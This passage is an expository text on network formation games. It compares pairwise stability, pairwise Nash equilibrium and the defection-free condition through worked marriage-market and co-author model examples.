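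The connections model satisfies the condition with α = 1. If cutting the link ij would lengthen player i's shortest path to some player k, then every shortest path from i to k begins with ij, so cutting a different link of i's would not lengthen the path to k. Each player k therefore contributes to at most one of the losses from cutting i's links separately. Cutting a group of these links together moves k at least as far away as cutting any one of them, so the joint loss of benefits is at least the sum of the separate losses. The joint saving in link costs equals the sum of the separate savings.

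In the four-player circle with a cost of 0.3 per link, a player who cuts one link loses only 0.075, because the other link still connects that player to everyone, directly or indirectly. A player who cuts both links loses 0.65.

Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç also verify the condition for a model in which contacts pass on information. If each contact independently fails to pass on the news half the time, a player with one contact has a 50% chance of hearing it, and a player with two has a 75% chance. Losing one of the two contacts lowers the chance by 25 percentage points, and losing both lowers it by 75.

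Gilles and Sarangi offer a condition that looks weaker, which they call network convexity. Whenever a player's losses from cutting each link in a set separately add up to at least 0, the loss from cutting them all together must also be at least 0. They state that the one-link and many-link tests give the same result only if this condition holds in every network, but that is stronger than necessary. Suppose a player would lose 3 by cutting one link, gain 1 by cutting another, and gain 1 by cutting both. The separate losses add up to 2 and the joint loss is −1, so network convexity fails. But the player gains by cutting the second link alone, so the network fails both tests. Their proof uses only networks that pass the one-link test. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç avoid the problem by imposing their condition only on pairwise stable networks.

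### A foundation without joint moves

Both conditions assume that two players can coordinate on a new link. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç asked whether the same networks could arise when players write their lists separately. They used proper equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that Myerson introduced in 1978. In this refinement, players occasionally make mistakes, and of two possible mistakes, the one more harmful to the player is at most ε times as likely as the other. A proper equilibrium is the limit of such play as ε shrinks to zero.

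Suppose i and j would both gain from a link, but neither lists the other. Listing j makes a difference to i only if j lists i by mistake. The least harmful such mistake is for j to add i to an otherwise unchanged list, which does j no harm because i has not listed j. Mistakes that also disturb j's other links harm j more and are therefore much rarer. Player i can then judge the link by its value in the current network and should list j, so the original lists were not a proper equilibrium.

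Trembling-hand perfection, which also allows for rare mistakes but does not rank them by how much they reduce the player's payoff, is too weak for this argument. In one of Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç's examples, player 1 always wants links to players 2 and 3, who each lose 1 from such a link. Players 2 and 3 each get 1 from a link with each other if neither has a link to player 1, and −2 if one of them does. Suppose player 1 lists both of the others, who list nobody. If player 2 lists player 3 instead, player 2 gets 1 if player 3 mistakenly lists only player 2, and −2 if player 3 mistakenly lists both of the others. If these mistakes are equally likely, player 2 should list nobody, so trembling-hand perfection allows the empty network. But listing player 1 lowers player 3's payoff, while listing player 2 does not. Proper equilibrium therefore makes the second mistake much rarer than the first,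 so player 2 lists player 3 and the empty network is ruled out.

The general result requires that no player be indifferent to any change in their own links. Otherwise, a player might mistakenly swap one partner for another without losing anything, and that mistake could be more likely than the harmless mistake used in the argument. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç construct a four-player example in which this happens, and two players who would both gain from a link never form it.

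They also prove that, in the other direction, a pairwise Nash equilibrium is a proper equilibrium outcome if two conditions hold. First, every cut must change the payoff of the player who makes it. Second, if each link that others want with a player would hurt that player when added alone, no combination of those links may help, even if the player drops existing partners at the same time.

An example shows why this condition is needed. Player 1 prefers player 3 to player 2 as a partner, but is worse off with both than with player 2 alone. Players 2 and 3 each want a link to player 1 but not to each other. The network {12} is a pairwise Nash equilibrium because player 1 gains nothing by adding player 3 or by cutting player 2. But player 3 always does best to list player 1, so player 1 can replace player 2 with player 3 just by writing a different list.

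If adding any missing link would make both of its players worse off, the further condition holds automatically. The four-player star at a cost of 0.3 is therefore a proper equilibrium outcome. So are the unstable marriages of Adam and Rosa, Ben and Sara, and Carl and Tina. Carl and Rosa want to leave their spouses for each other, but each would be worse off with two spouses, so neither lists the other. Proper equilibrium can replace the assumption that pairs coordinate on adding a link, but it does not rule out outcomes in which two people would gain from linking only if both first dropped their current partners.

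### Similar names for different tests

Other authors have changed the number of links that a player may cut, often without changing the name much.

Corbo and Parkes (2005), in *The price of selfish behavior in bilateral network formation*, study players who build links to route traffic. Each player wants short paths to everyone else and pays for each of their own links, and a link forms only if both players agree. Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation*, note that Corbo and Parkes used Jackson and Wolinsky's pairwise stability, which considers changes to one link at a time. Letting a player cut several links at once would not change which networks are stable in this game, because the argument about shortest paths in the connections model also applies here.

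Corbo and Parkes also compared their game with an older one in which either player can build a link alone, and stated that every stable network of the older game is stable in theirs. Friedrich and colleagues treat this as a conjecture and disprove it. In the older game only the builder pays, so the other player may want a link that they would cut if they had to share the cost.

In *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, Blume, Easley and colleagues study links that are profitable but can spread failure, such as those between banks. A player can either cut all their links or keep them all. They prove that in every stable network the worst-off player gets only a small fraction of what the best network would provide. Their stability condition is weaker than pairwise Nash equilibrium, so the result also holds for every pairwise Nash equilibrium.

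*Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2022) studies players who choose both their partners and an action, such as how hard to study. Its definition of pairwise Nash stability lets a player drop any set of study partners and change effort in the same move. The main results use stricter versions, in which indifference is enough to make a network unstable.

| Source | Name | What a player may cut | Missing links that upset the network |
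|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Wolinsky | Pairwise stable | One link | One end gains and the other does not lose |
| Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç | Pairwise-Nash | Any set of links | One end gains and the other does not lose |
| Blume and colleagues | Stable | All links together | One end gains and the other does not lose |
| Gilles and Sarangi | Strictly pairwise stable | Any set of links | At least one end does not lose |
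| Sadler and Golub | Strictly pairwise stable | One link, even if indifferent | Neither end loses |

The last two rows share a name but differ in both respects. Dwork and colleagues' terms can cause similar confusion, because they use "pairwise Nash" for the one-link test and describe Blume and colleagues' condition as a relaxation of it. That condition relaxes pairwise Nash equilibrium in Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç's sense, but not the one-link test. The workshop owner's complete network passes the one-link test and fails Blume and colleagues' test, because the owner gains by cutting both links. If the owner instead earned 1 from two links, 2 from one and 0 from none, the results would be reversed.

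### Players who may disappear

*Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (Lombardi, Ciardiello and Liu, 2026) uses pairwise stability in a connections model where some players may drop out after everyone has paid for their links, as when a firm signs up suppliers that later go bankrupt. Each player survives independently with probability p, and the survivors benefit from whatever connections are left.

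Their formulas give these ranges of pairwise stability for four players and a decay of 0.5:

| Network | Link costs if everyone survives | Link costs if each survives with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.205 |
| Circle | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.205 to 0.341 |
| Star | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.223 to 0.405 |
| Empty | From 0.5 | From 0.405 |

Failure makes every link less valuable, since a link is useful only if both ends survive. At a cost of 0.3, the centre of the star starts cutting links once the survival probability falls below about 0.77.

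Without failures, at least one of the complete network, the star and the empty network is pairwise stable at every link cost, so a pairwise stable network always exists. With failures, none of the three is pairwise stable at costs between 0.205 and 0.223 in this example. Two outer players in a star have an extra reason to link, because the centre may fail and disconnect them. The circle is pairwise stable at these costs, since each pair of opposite players has two common partners instead of one.

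Lombardi and colleagues prove that the same approach works for any number of players. They divide the players into groups of equal size, with one smaller group for any remainder, and link everyone to everyone outside their own group. Groups of one give the complete network, groups of two among four players give the circle, and a single group gives the empty network. Each network is pairwise stable over a range of costs, and the ranges for successive group sizes meet or overlap, so at least one of these networks is pairwise stable at any cost.

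They test only the deletion of one link at a time, but in their stable networks no player gains by deleting several at once either. For any given set of survivors, the benefits are those of an ordinary connections model, so losing several links reduces a player's benefits by at least the sum of the reductions from losing each one separately. Since this is true for every set of survivors, it is also true on average. By Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç's theorem, the pairwise stable networks are therefore again exactly the pairwise Nash equilibria.

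## A marriage market drawn as a network: the defection-free condition

The unstable matching that pairs Adam with Rosa, Ben with Sara, and Carl with Tina is both a pairwise stable network and a pairwise Nash equilibrium. A market with two couples is small enough to check every possible network and see what the two tests miss.

Suppose Frank and Fiona like each other best, and so do Hugo and Helen. Everyone gets 2 from marrying their favourite, 1 from marrying the other person of the opposite sex, 0 from being single, and −10 from having two partners. Links run only between a man and a woman, so there are four possible links and 16 networks:

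| Networks | Number | Payoffs | Who gains from changing one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marriages | 1 | 0 each | Any man and woman, by marrying |
| One marriage | 4 | 2 or 1 for each spouse, 0 for the others | The two single people, by marrying |
| Somebody has two partners | 9 | −10 for at least one person | That person, by leaving either partner |
| Frank–Fiona, Hugo–Helen | 1 | 2 each | Nobody |
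| Frank–Helen, Hugo–Fiona | 1 | 1 each | Nobody |

The last two networks are pairwise stable. In both, anyone who left their spouse would fall to a payoff of 0, and anyone who took a second spouse would fall to −10. Both networks are also pairwise Nash equilibria, because nobody has more than one link and so nobody can cut several at once.

But when Frank is married to Helen and Hugo to Fiona, everyone has their second choice. Frank and Fiona are a blocking pair, because each would raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by leaving their spouse and marrying the other. Hugo and Helen are a blocking pair for the same reason, so all four would be better off in the other matching.

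### Why the one-link test misses the blocking pairs

For Frank and Fiona to become a couple, Frank has to leave Helen, Fiona has to leave Hugo, and the two have to marry. If they marry first, each one's payoff falls from 1 to −10. If Frank leaves Helen first, his payoff falls from 1 to 0, and Fiona must then accept the same loss before they can marry. Whatever the order, the first step hurts whoever takes it. Pairwise stability depends only on changes to one link at a time, so it doesn't take into account that Frank and Fiona would each get 2 as a couple instead of 1.

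The exact size of the penalty for having two partners matters little as long as two partners are worth 1 or less, in which case the one-link test does not detect the blocking pair. If two partners were worth 1.5, Frank and Fiona would both gain by marrying while keeping their old spouses, so the network would fail the one-link test. Each would then leave the old spouse and go from 1.5 to 2.

Side payments wouldn't make a second marriage worthwhile either, because it would take Frank and Fiona's combined payoff from 2 to −20. The second-choice couples also meet the stricter conditions of Gilles and Sarangi and of Sadler and Golub, which can rule out a network because of some moves that people are indifferent to, since each of the changes considered here would make everyone who takes part in it strictly worse off.

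The same problem arises in any marriage market where having two spouses is worse than having one. A married person refuses every additional link, so a matching passes the one-link test exactly when nobody would rather be single and no two single people would accept each other. How people rank their acceptable partners doesn't affect the result.

In the market of Adam, Ben, Carl, Rosa, Sara and Tina, for example, all six ways of forming three couples pass the test, but only one is stable. It is the matching that deferred acceptance produced, which gives every woman her first choice and every man the best partner he has in any stable matching. There cannot be a second stable matching, because it would give some man a worse partner, and he would form a blocking pair with the woman he had lost, whose first choice he is.

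### Linking and leaving in one move

Dwork and colleagues let two players form a link while each drops any of their existing partners. This is a defection, though it has nothing to do with defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Write g + ij − S for the network g with the link ij added and the links in S deleted. The network g is a defection-free pairwise Nash equilibrium if it meets two requirements:

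- For every link ij missing from g, every set S of i's links and every set T of j's links, at least one of the two players does not gain: uᵢ(g + ij − S) ≤ uᵢ(g) or uⱼ(g + ij − T) ≤ uⱼ(g).
- For every link ij in g, neither end gains by cutting it: uᵢ(g − ij) ≤ uᵢ(g) and uⱼ(g − ij) ≤ uⱼ(g).

Either set may be empty, so the first requirement also covers a pair who link without dropping anyone. Each player's inequality leaves out the links the other player cuts, which makes no difference when players care only about their own partners.

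To test the second-choice couples, let i be Frank and j be Fiona, let S contain Frank's link to Helen, and let T contain Fiona's link to Hugo. If Frank and Fiona replace these links with a link to each other, both their payoffs rise from 1 to 2, so the network fails. The network of favourite couples passes because everyone already gets 2, the highest possible payoff. It is the only one of the 16 networks that passes and the only stable matching.

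Dwork and colleagues argue that two people can easily coordinate on linking to each other and leaving others at the same time, and that stable matching rests on the same idea. This seems right for someone who signs a contract with a new employer and resigns from the old job on the same day. The argument is less convincing when leaving takes months, because the new partner may change their mind in the meantime. Frank would then risk giving up 1 and ending up with 0, as he does under the one-link test.

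The people left behind can't prevent a defection, and they can lose more than the couple gains. Suppose Hugo now values Fiona at 5 and Helen values Frank at 5, while all the other values stay the same. The second-choice couples now have a total payoff of 12, because Frank and Fiona get 1 each and Hugo and Helen get 5 each. Frank and Fiona would still leave to marry each other. Hugo and Helen would then marry and get 2 each, and the total would be 8. Only this outcome passes the defection-free test. Hugo and Helen would be willing to pay their spouses to stay, but payoffs in a marriage market can't be transferred.

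### Cutting one link or several

The definition allows a player to cut several links while forming a new one, but a player who forms no new link may cut only one. Dwork and colleagues prove that in their game the equilibria would be the same if players could cut any number of links.

In that game, contacts pass on job offers, and a person who loses one contact can still rely on the others. A person with two contacts, each of whom independently provides an offer with probability 0.25, has a 0.4375 chance of at least one offer. Losing one contact lowers that chance by 0.1875, to 0.25, and losing the other lowers it by a further 0.25. If an offer is worth 1, dropping both contacts raises the person's payoff only if maintaining each contact costs more than 0.21875, which is half of 0.4375. At any such cost, dropping just one contact also raises the payoff, because the cost saved exceeds the 0.1875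 lost.

The same holds for any number of contacts, because the payoffs in this game are submodular in Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç's sense, so a player who gains by cutting several links at once also gains by cutting one of them alone.

The equivalence can fail under other payoffs. The workshop owner gains by cutting both links but loses by cutting only one. Under the printed definition, the owner cannot cut both in the complete network, because there is no missing link to add.

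The marriage market has the same problem once somebody can have three partners. Suppose one woman is linked to all three men in the market, and having two or more partners is worth −10 to her. If she leaves one husband, she still has two and still gets −10. Each man has his only possible wife and doesn't want to leave. No link is missing, so the network satisfies the printed definition, although the woman would be better off leaving two husbands at once. The network is not even a Nash equilibrium outcome of the link announcement game, because she would do better by naming only one man.

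One fix is to change the payoffs so that each extra partner lowers a player's payoff further, for example to −10 for two partners and −20 for three. The woman would then gain by leaving one husband, and again by leaving another. A more general fix is to replace the second requirement with the version that Dwork and colleagues prove equivalent in their game: for every player i and every set S of i's links, uᵢ(g − S) ≤ uᵢ(g). Every network that meets both requirements is then a Nash equilibrium outcome of the link announcement game, whatever the payoffs.

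### The same condition as Gale and Shapley's

With this version of the second requirement, a network is a defection-free pairwise Nash equilibrium if and only if it is a stable matching. This holds for any number of men and women under the following payoffs. Being single is worth 0, having two or more partners is worth −10, and having one partner is worth an amount that depends only on who the partner is. These amounts are all above −10, none is 0, and nobody values two possible partners equally. A partner with a negative value is unacceptable.

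Nobody has more than one partner in such an equilibrium, because a person with two or more partners gets −10 and could get 0 by leaving them all. The network is therefore a matching, and the rest of the proof compares the requirements for matchings.

A married person can cut only the link to their spouse, and doing so changes their payoff from the spouse's value to 0. Nobody gains from cutting a link if and only if nobody has an unacceptable partner.

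Suppose John and Mary are not married to each other. If John is married and takes Mary as a second wife, he gets −10, which is less than he has now. He can gain only by leaving his wife as he marries Mary, and he then gets the value he places on Mary. If he is single, he gets that value without leaving anyone. The same is true of Mary. They can therefore both gain exactly when each prefers the other to their current situation, which is the definition of a blocking pair. So a matching meets the two defection-free requirements exactly when it has no unacceptable partners and no blocking pairs.

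Gale and Shapley showed that deferred acceptance always finds a stable matching, so every marriage market of this kind has a defection-free pairwise Nash equilibrium. Networks with other payoffs may not have one. Each step in the cycle among Jackson's four traders adds or cuts one link, and everyone who takes part in the step strictly gains. The defection-free condition allows all of these moves, so the same four networks that fail pairwise stability also fail this condition.

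In a marriage market, allowing larger groups to move together rules out no additional networks. Suppose that, starting from a stable matching, a group could change its members' links so that all of them gained. No member ends up with two partners, because that is worth −10. No member gains by becoming single, because nobody had an unacceptable partner. Every member must therefore end up with one new partner, who had to consent and so belongs to the group and also gains. These two people prefer each other to what they had before, so they form a blocking pair, which contradicts stability. A defection-free network in this setting is therefore also a strong equilibrium outcome. In other settings, such as the three-player example of Luo and colleagues, groups of three can make changes that pairs cannot. For ten married couples, it is enough to check for unacceptable spouses and test the 90 pairs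 of a man and a woman who are not married to each other.

Dwork and colleagues describe their model as a generalisation of the stable matching problem in which people can have several partners and their preferences can depend on how many links those partners have. This description fits their equilibrium condition, which applies to any payoffs, including those of a marriage market. It fits their basic job-offer game less well, because all the players in that game are identical and the value of a contact depends only on how many contacts that person has. The game therefore cannot represent a market in which Frank prefers Fiona while Hugo prefers Helen.

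### When people are indifferent

Gale and Shapley assumed that nobody is indifferent between two possible partners. If people can be indifferent, it matters whether both members of a pair must gain before they move. The defection-free condition requires both players to strictly gain, while Jackson and Wolinsky's rule for new links requires only that one gains and the other does not lose.

Suppose that Frank and Hugo now value both women at 2, while Fiona still prefers Frank and Helen still prefers Hugo. When Frank is married to Helen and Hugo to Fiona, the men get 2 each and the women get 1 each. Each woman would rather marry the other man, but neither man would gain from switching. The matching is therefore defection-free, even though the other matching would raise both women's payoffs to 2 without lowering the men's. If people also agreed to switch when they were indifferent, Frank would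 agree to marry Fiona, and only the better matching would be defection-free.

However, counting indifference as consent can leave a market without any stable network. Suppose two men want to marry the same woman, who wants to be married but doesn't care which of them she marries. Whichever man she marries, the other would gain by taking his place and she would not lose. If she is single, she and either man would both gain by marrying, and if she has two husbands, she wants to leave one. So no network is stable under this rule, but each of the two possible marriages is stable if both players must strictly gain.

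More generally, a stable matching always exists if a pair defects only when both players strictly gain. Deferred acceptance finds one once all ties are broken arbitrarily. Any pair who would both strictly gain under their true preferences would also both gain under the tie-free lists, and deferred acceptance leaves no such pair. The same reasoning covers people who are indifferent between marrying someone and staying single. How ties are broken can affect which matching results, and in the example with Frank and Hugo it can produce the worse one.

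Indifference is common in models where people care about how many partners they have but not who those partners are. Pongou and Serrano (2013), in *Volume of Trade and Dynamic Network Formation in Two-Sided Economies*, study men and women who each have an ideal number of partners, with men's ideal number higher than women's. Links form and break over time, and a person can sometimes add one link and delete another in the same move.

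Suppose two men would each like two partners, two women would each like one, and everyone is better off the closer they are to their ideal number. The pairwise stable networks are the four in which each woman has exactly one partner. At least one man then has fewer partners than he wants, but neither woman will add a second. The defection-free condition accepts the same four networks, since a woman who exchanges one man for the other gains nothing. If her indifference counted as consent, all four would fail, because a man with fewer than two partners could always persuade a woman to leave the other man for him. The other man would then want her back.

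Jackson and Wolinsky considered requiring both players to gain strictly from a new link. They write that most of their discussion does not depend on this choice, but they give an example in which it does. Four players share a total value of 1 in the network {14, 23, 24, 34}, with 1/8 going to player 1, 1/4 each to players 2 and 3, and 3/8 to player 4. If players 1 and 2 link, the total stays at 1 but everyone gets 1/4. Player 1 gains and player 2 is indifferent, so the link forms under their usual rule but not under the stricter one. Two of their theorems give conditions under which the value of a network must be shared equally, and both fail under the stricter rule.

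Because both players must gain from a defection, a defection-free network need not be pairwise stable in Jackson and Wolinsky's sense. If a link is worth 1 to a woman and 0 to the only man, the network without the link is defection-free because the man would not gain from adding it. That network is not pairwise stable, because the woman would gain and the man would not lose. If nobody is ever indifferent to a change in their own links, this cannot happen, and every defection-free pairwise Nash equilibrium is also a pairwise Nash equilibrium.

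Matching theorists also use the stricter rule in models where the value of a relationship depends on how both partners behave. *Stable Matching Games* (2020) models each couple's relationship as a game. In its version without binding promises, a pair blocks a matching only if their game has a Nash equilibrium that would make both strictly better off. Suppose Frank and Fiona's game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation would give them 3 each but the only equilibrium gives them 1 each. If they get 2 each with their current spouses, they stay with those spouses, because neither could trust the other to cooperate.

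### Where the condition came from

Jackson and Wolinsky introduced pairwise stability in their 1996 paper, and their closing discussion mentions a condition that also lets players combine a new link with cuts to existing ones. They did not state this condition formally or analyse it in general. Their introduction lists the marriage problem among the specific settings in which economists had already studied links that the players choose.

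According to Dwork and colleagues, the condition in that discussion is a minor variation of their own, and Alison Watts used it in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation* (2001). Neither paper called it defection-free. Dwork and colleagues introduced the name and the formal definition above in 2024, and analyzed the networks that satisfy the condition in their job-offer game.

The other part of the name has a separate history. Robert Gilles's survey, *Building social networks under consent*, credits Goyal and Joshi (2006) with pairwise Nash equilibrium, which refines equilibrium in Myerson's link announcement game by letting two players coordinate their changes. Gilles finds such conditions natural but sees limited benefit in them, because he thinks the existing versions of pairwise stability already capture what pairs can do together. The marriage market is a good reason to disagree, since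 Frank's marriage to Helen and Hugo's to Fiona count as stable under every version that treats cutting and linking as separate moves, although all four would rather change partners.

Jackson and Wolinsky had a different concern, that a more demanding condition may leave some models with no stable network. Their example was a model in which researchers choose their co-authors.

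## The co-author model: what changes when linked pairs may act together

In the co-author model of Jackson and Wolinsky, the players are researchers and a link is a joint project. Each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among their projects, so somebody with three projects spends a third of the unit on each. A co-author can therefore become less valuable by starting other projects.

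Write dᵢ for the degree of researcher i, which here is the number of projects. From a project with j, researcher i receives

1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ + 1/(dᵢ × dⱼ).

The first two terms are the time that the two researchers put in. The third is a synergy between them, which is largest when neither has any other project. A researcher's payoff is the sum over all their projects, or 0 if they have none. Since a researcher's own time always adds up to 1, the payoff simplifies to

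uᵢ(g) = 1 + (1 + 1/dᵢ) × (sum of 1/dⱼ over i's co-authors j).

Suppose Nora and Omar work only with each other. Each gets 1 from their own time, 1 from the other's time and 1 from the synergy, for a payoff of 3. If Omar starts a second project with Petra, he has only half his time left for Nora. She still gets 1 from her own time, but only 0.5 from his and 0.5 from the synergy, so her payoff falls to 2. Omar doesn't need her consent, because the new link is between him and Petra.

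Dwork and colleagues put this model in a class they call mutual support games, in which people benefit from their direct links but may harm others by forming them. In the connections model, by contrast, a partner's new link does no harm and may bring useful indirect contacts.

### Efficient pairs and crowded groups

With an even number of researchers, total payoff is highest when they work in separate pairs. The total is the sum of three terms over all researchers. Researchers' own time contributes 1 each. Their co-authors' time contributes another 1 each on average, since all the time one person gives is received by someone else. The synergy terms of researcher i add up to the average of 1/dⱼ over i's co-authors, which is at most 1, and equals 1 only if none of those co-authors has another project. The total is therefore at most 3 per researcher, and only separate pairs reach it.

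With three researchers, the best network is a line. According to the payoffs that Caulier and colleagues list, the researcher in the middle gets 4 and the other two get 2 each, for a total of 8, compared with 7.5 in the complete network.

Pairwise stable networks have many more links. Jackson and Wolinsky show that researcher i gains from a new project with j exactly when

(dᵢ + 2)/(dⱼ + 1) > the average of 1/dₖ over i's current co-authors k,

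where the right-hand side is 0 if i has no co-authors. That side is never more than 1. If j has no more projects than i, the left-hand side is greater than 1, so researchers always want to work with anyone who is no busier than they are. Two equally busy researchers therefore always link, and if two researchers stay unlinked, it is the less busy one who refuses.

They also prove that in a pairwise stable network, anyone who keeps a project with one colleague would gain from a project with any other colleague who is no busier than the first. Roughly, this is because each new project takes less time from the existing ones than the last did.

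The busiest researcher has D projects. Each of this person's co-authors would gain from a project with anybody, because nobody is busier than the colleague they already have. The co-authors must therefore all be linked to each other, which gives each of them D links inside the group. Nobody has more than D links, so none of them has a link to an outsider, and the group is fully linked and separate from everyone else. The same argument applies to the remaining researchers, so the network consists of separate, fully linked groups. No two groups are the same size, because members of equal-sized groups would be equally busy and would link to each other.

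The group sizes must be very different. A member of a group of n refuses a link with a member of a larger group of m when (n + 1)/m < 1/(n − 1), so m must be greater than n² − 1. Since group sizes are whole numbers, m must be at least n². Jackson and Wolinsky's statement that m must be greater than n² is slightly too strict. A pair and a group of four can coexist, because starting a project with one of the four would lower a pair member's payoff from 3 to 2.875. If the two smallest groups have two and four members, a third group needs at least 16 and a fourth at least 256.

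In *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* (2014), Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues used a computer to check every possible network shape with three to eight researchers for pairwise stability. With up to five researchers, only the complete network is pairwise stable. With six, seven or eight, a network made up of one linked pair and a fully linked group of everyone else is also pairwise stable. They also simulated researchers adding or cutting one link at a time, starting from every possible shape. About 99% of the runs with six or more researchers ended in the complete network, as did all the runs with fewer.

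### Four researchers

Suppose Nora works only with Omar, and Petra only with Quinn. Omar and Petra can each raise their payoff from 3 to 3.25 by starting a project together. This leads to a series of further links:

| Network | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 3 each | 12 |
| Line, after Omar and Petra link | 3.25 for Omar and Petra, 2 for Nora and Quinn | 10.5 |
| Circle, after Nora and Quinn link | 2.5 each | 10 |
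| Circle with one diagonal | 2.78 for the two it joins, 2 for the others | 9.56 |
| Complete network | 2.33 each | 9.33 |

Every new link benefits both researchers who form it, yet all four end up worse off than they were in pairs.

No researcher can gain by unilaterally dropping projects from the complete network. Dropping one project lowers the researcher's payoff from 2.33 to 2, dropping two lowers it to 1.67, and dropping all three lowers it to 0. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç prove that, for any number of researchers, the pairwise stable networks in this model are the same as the pairwise Nash equilibria. They also show that the complete network is a proper equilibrium outcome, so it can arise even if researchers choose their co-authors without coordination.

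Omar and Petra might hesitate to link if they could foresee what would follow. Morbitzer and colleagues consider researchers who look two steps ahead and assume that whoever moves next will not look ahead. After Omar and Petra link, the next link could complete the circle, leaving them with 2.5 each, or connect one of them to the other's old partner, giving 3.67 to the one with the extra link and 2.25 to the other. The average of these three payoffs is 2.81, less than the 3 each gets in the original pairs. The pairs are therefore stable if researchers judge a move by its average or worst outcome, but not if they judge it by its best.

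Looking ahead helps less in larger groups. When researchers based their decisions on the average, about half of the simulations with four researchers still ended in the complete network, as did 98% of those with eight.

### When two co-authors cut their other links together

In the complete network, Nora and Omar could agree to drop all their projects with Petra and Quinn. Each would then get 3 instead of 2.33. Petra and Quinn would also get 3, because they would be left working only with each other.

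Jackson and Wolinsky point out that if any two players may cut any of their existing links at the same time, no network in this model is stable. Such a network would also have to be pairwise stable, so it would consist of fully linked groups of different sizes. In a group of m researchers, each gets 2 + 1/(m − 1), which is at most 2.5 if m is three or more. Any two members could then get 3 by keeping only each other. The only way to avoid this is to have no group larger than two. But there can be only one pair, since no two groups are the same size, and nobody stays alone, since a researcher with no projects gains from any project and everyone else wants a colleague who is less busy. With three or more researchers, some group must therefore have at least three members. (With only two researchers, the pair is stable.)

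The four researchers can therefore cycle through the same networks. Two of them leave the complete network to work only with each other, which produces two pairs. A researcher in one pair then starts a project with a researcher in the other, and further links restore the complete network.

The defection-free condition of Dwork and colleagues gives a different result. The complete network passes, although Nora and Omar would both prefer to work only with each other. The condition allows joint moves only by unlinked pairs, and the complete network has no such pairs. Nobody gains by cutting links on their own either. This comparison is derived here from the two definitions, not taken from either paper.

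| Four researchers | Pairwise stable | Defection-free | Stable if linked pairs may also cut other links together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | No | No | No |
| Complete network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any other network | No | No | No |

The two pairs are the best network for the four researchers, but they fail the defection-free test because Omar and Petra both gain by linking, without dropping anyone. Only the complete network passes, and it gives each researcher 0.67 less.

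The two rules do not differ in the marriage market. If payoffs depend only on who a player's own partners are, Nora doesn't care how many other partners Omar has. She could gain just as much by making her own cuts alone as by cutting links together with him. Allowing linked pairs to cut together therefore rules out no additional networks, provided the test already lets one person cut several links at once. Joint cuts matter in the co-author model because Nora benefits from Omar's cuts as well as her own.

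For the same reason, it matters here that the defection-free test leaves the new partner's cuts out of a player's gain. Suppose that twelve researchers form fully linked groups of three and nine. Each member of the smaller group gets 2.5, and each member of the larger one gets about 2.13. If one researcher from each group left to work only with the other, both would get 3. But the test calculates the payoff of the researcher from the smaller group as if the new partner kept all eight existing projects, which gives only 1.22. The network therefore passes the test, but it would fail if the calculation included the partner's cuts. The complete network passes either way.

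### Which rule is more natural?

The defection-free test allows two unlinked researchers to coordinate but not two co-authors, which seems odd. Suppose that every pair among four researchers is linked except Nora and Omar, who get 2 each. If the test allows both of them to cut links, they could start a project together, drop their other projects, and get 3 each. Once they are co-authors, the test no longer covers a joint move to this arrangement, although they now have more opportunity to discuss it.

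On the other hand, Nora and Omar may have trouble keeping such an agreement. Starting from the complete network, their payoffs depend on whether each of them drops Petra and Quinn. Nora's payoff comes first:

| | Omar drops his other projects | Omar keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Nora drops her other projects | 3, 3 | 1.67, 3.67 |
| Nora keeps them | 3.67, 1.67 | 2.33, 2.33 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nora does better by keeping her other projects whatever Omar does, and the same is true of Omar. In the marriage market, Frank and Fiona don't have this problem when they leave their spouses for each other, because neither wants to keep a second partner.

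If the defection-free test were extended to linked pairs without counting the other person's cuts, the complete network would still pass, because Nora would compare her current 2.33 with the 1.67 she gets if only she drops her other projects. The non-existence result therefore depends both on allowing Nora and Omar to act together and on each relying on the other to make the cuts.

That reliance would be reasonable if they could sign an exclusive contract, but a contract that keeps Omar from working with Petra would also prevent the new link that breaks up the pairs. Caulier and colleagues apply their group-consent rule to this model. If each pair is a laboratory, Omar needs Nora's consent to work with Petra, and Nora refuses because her payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Separate pairs are then stable for any even number of researchers, even against joint moves by larger groups.

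*Stability, Efficiency, and Contentedness of Social Storage Networks* (2016) requires both agents to agree before a link is deleted. Among the four researchers, that rule would protect the complete network but not the pairs. In the complete network, Nora could not drop Petra without Petra's agreement, and each one's payoff would fall from 2.33 to 2 if they ended their project. Starting from the pairs, Omar and Petra could still begin a project without asking Nora.

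The defection-free rule seems more natural for researchers who cannot make binding promises, at least in this example, while a rule like that of Caulier and colleagues fits better if they can. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's joint-cutting rule, Nora and Omar trust each other enough to give up their other projects, but either of them can then start a new one straight away. This could still describe researchers who can check that the cuts were made but cannot control what happens afterwards.

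Some collaborations may really keep changing, so the lack of a stable network is not in itself a reason to reject the rule that linked pairs may act together. There may also be no stable matching when people choose room-mates, even though each person has at most one partner. A rule that guarantees a stable network may do so by excluding moves that people would want to make.

In *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026) extend the co-author model to projects with any number of members. Researchers choose how much of their limited time to spend on each project. Any member can reduce the time spent on a project, but an increase must benefit every member and fit within their time limits. They prove that a stable arrangement always exists if payoffs are continuous and, as the time spent on any one project rises, no member's payoff falls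 and then rises. One of their co-author models always meets these conditions, and another, closer to the original, meets them if the penalty for a heavy workload rises steeply enough.

However, their stability condition covers changes to only one project at a time. Suppose a researcher spends all their time on a project that yields 1 per unit of time, and a colleague proposes one that would yield 2 for both of them. The researcher can't start the new project without cutting back on the old one, and cutting back without starting the new one is a loss. The arrangement therefore counts as stable, just as Frank's marriage to Helen does when he cannot leave her and marry Fiona in the same move.

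## A professional network that passes on job offers

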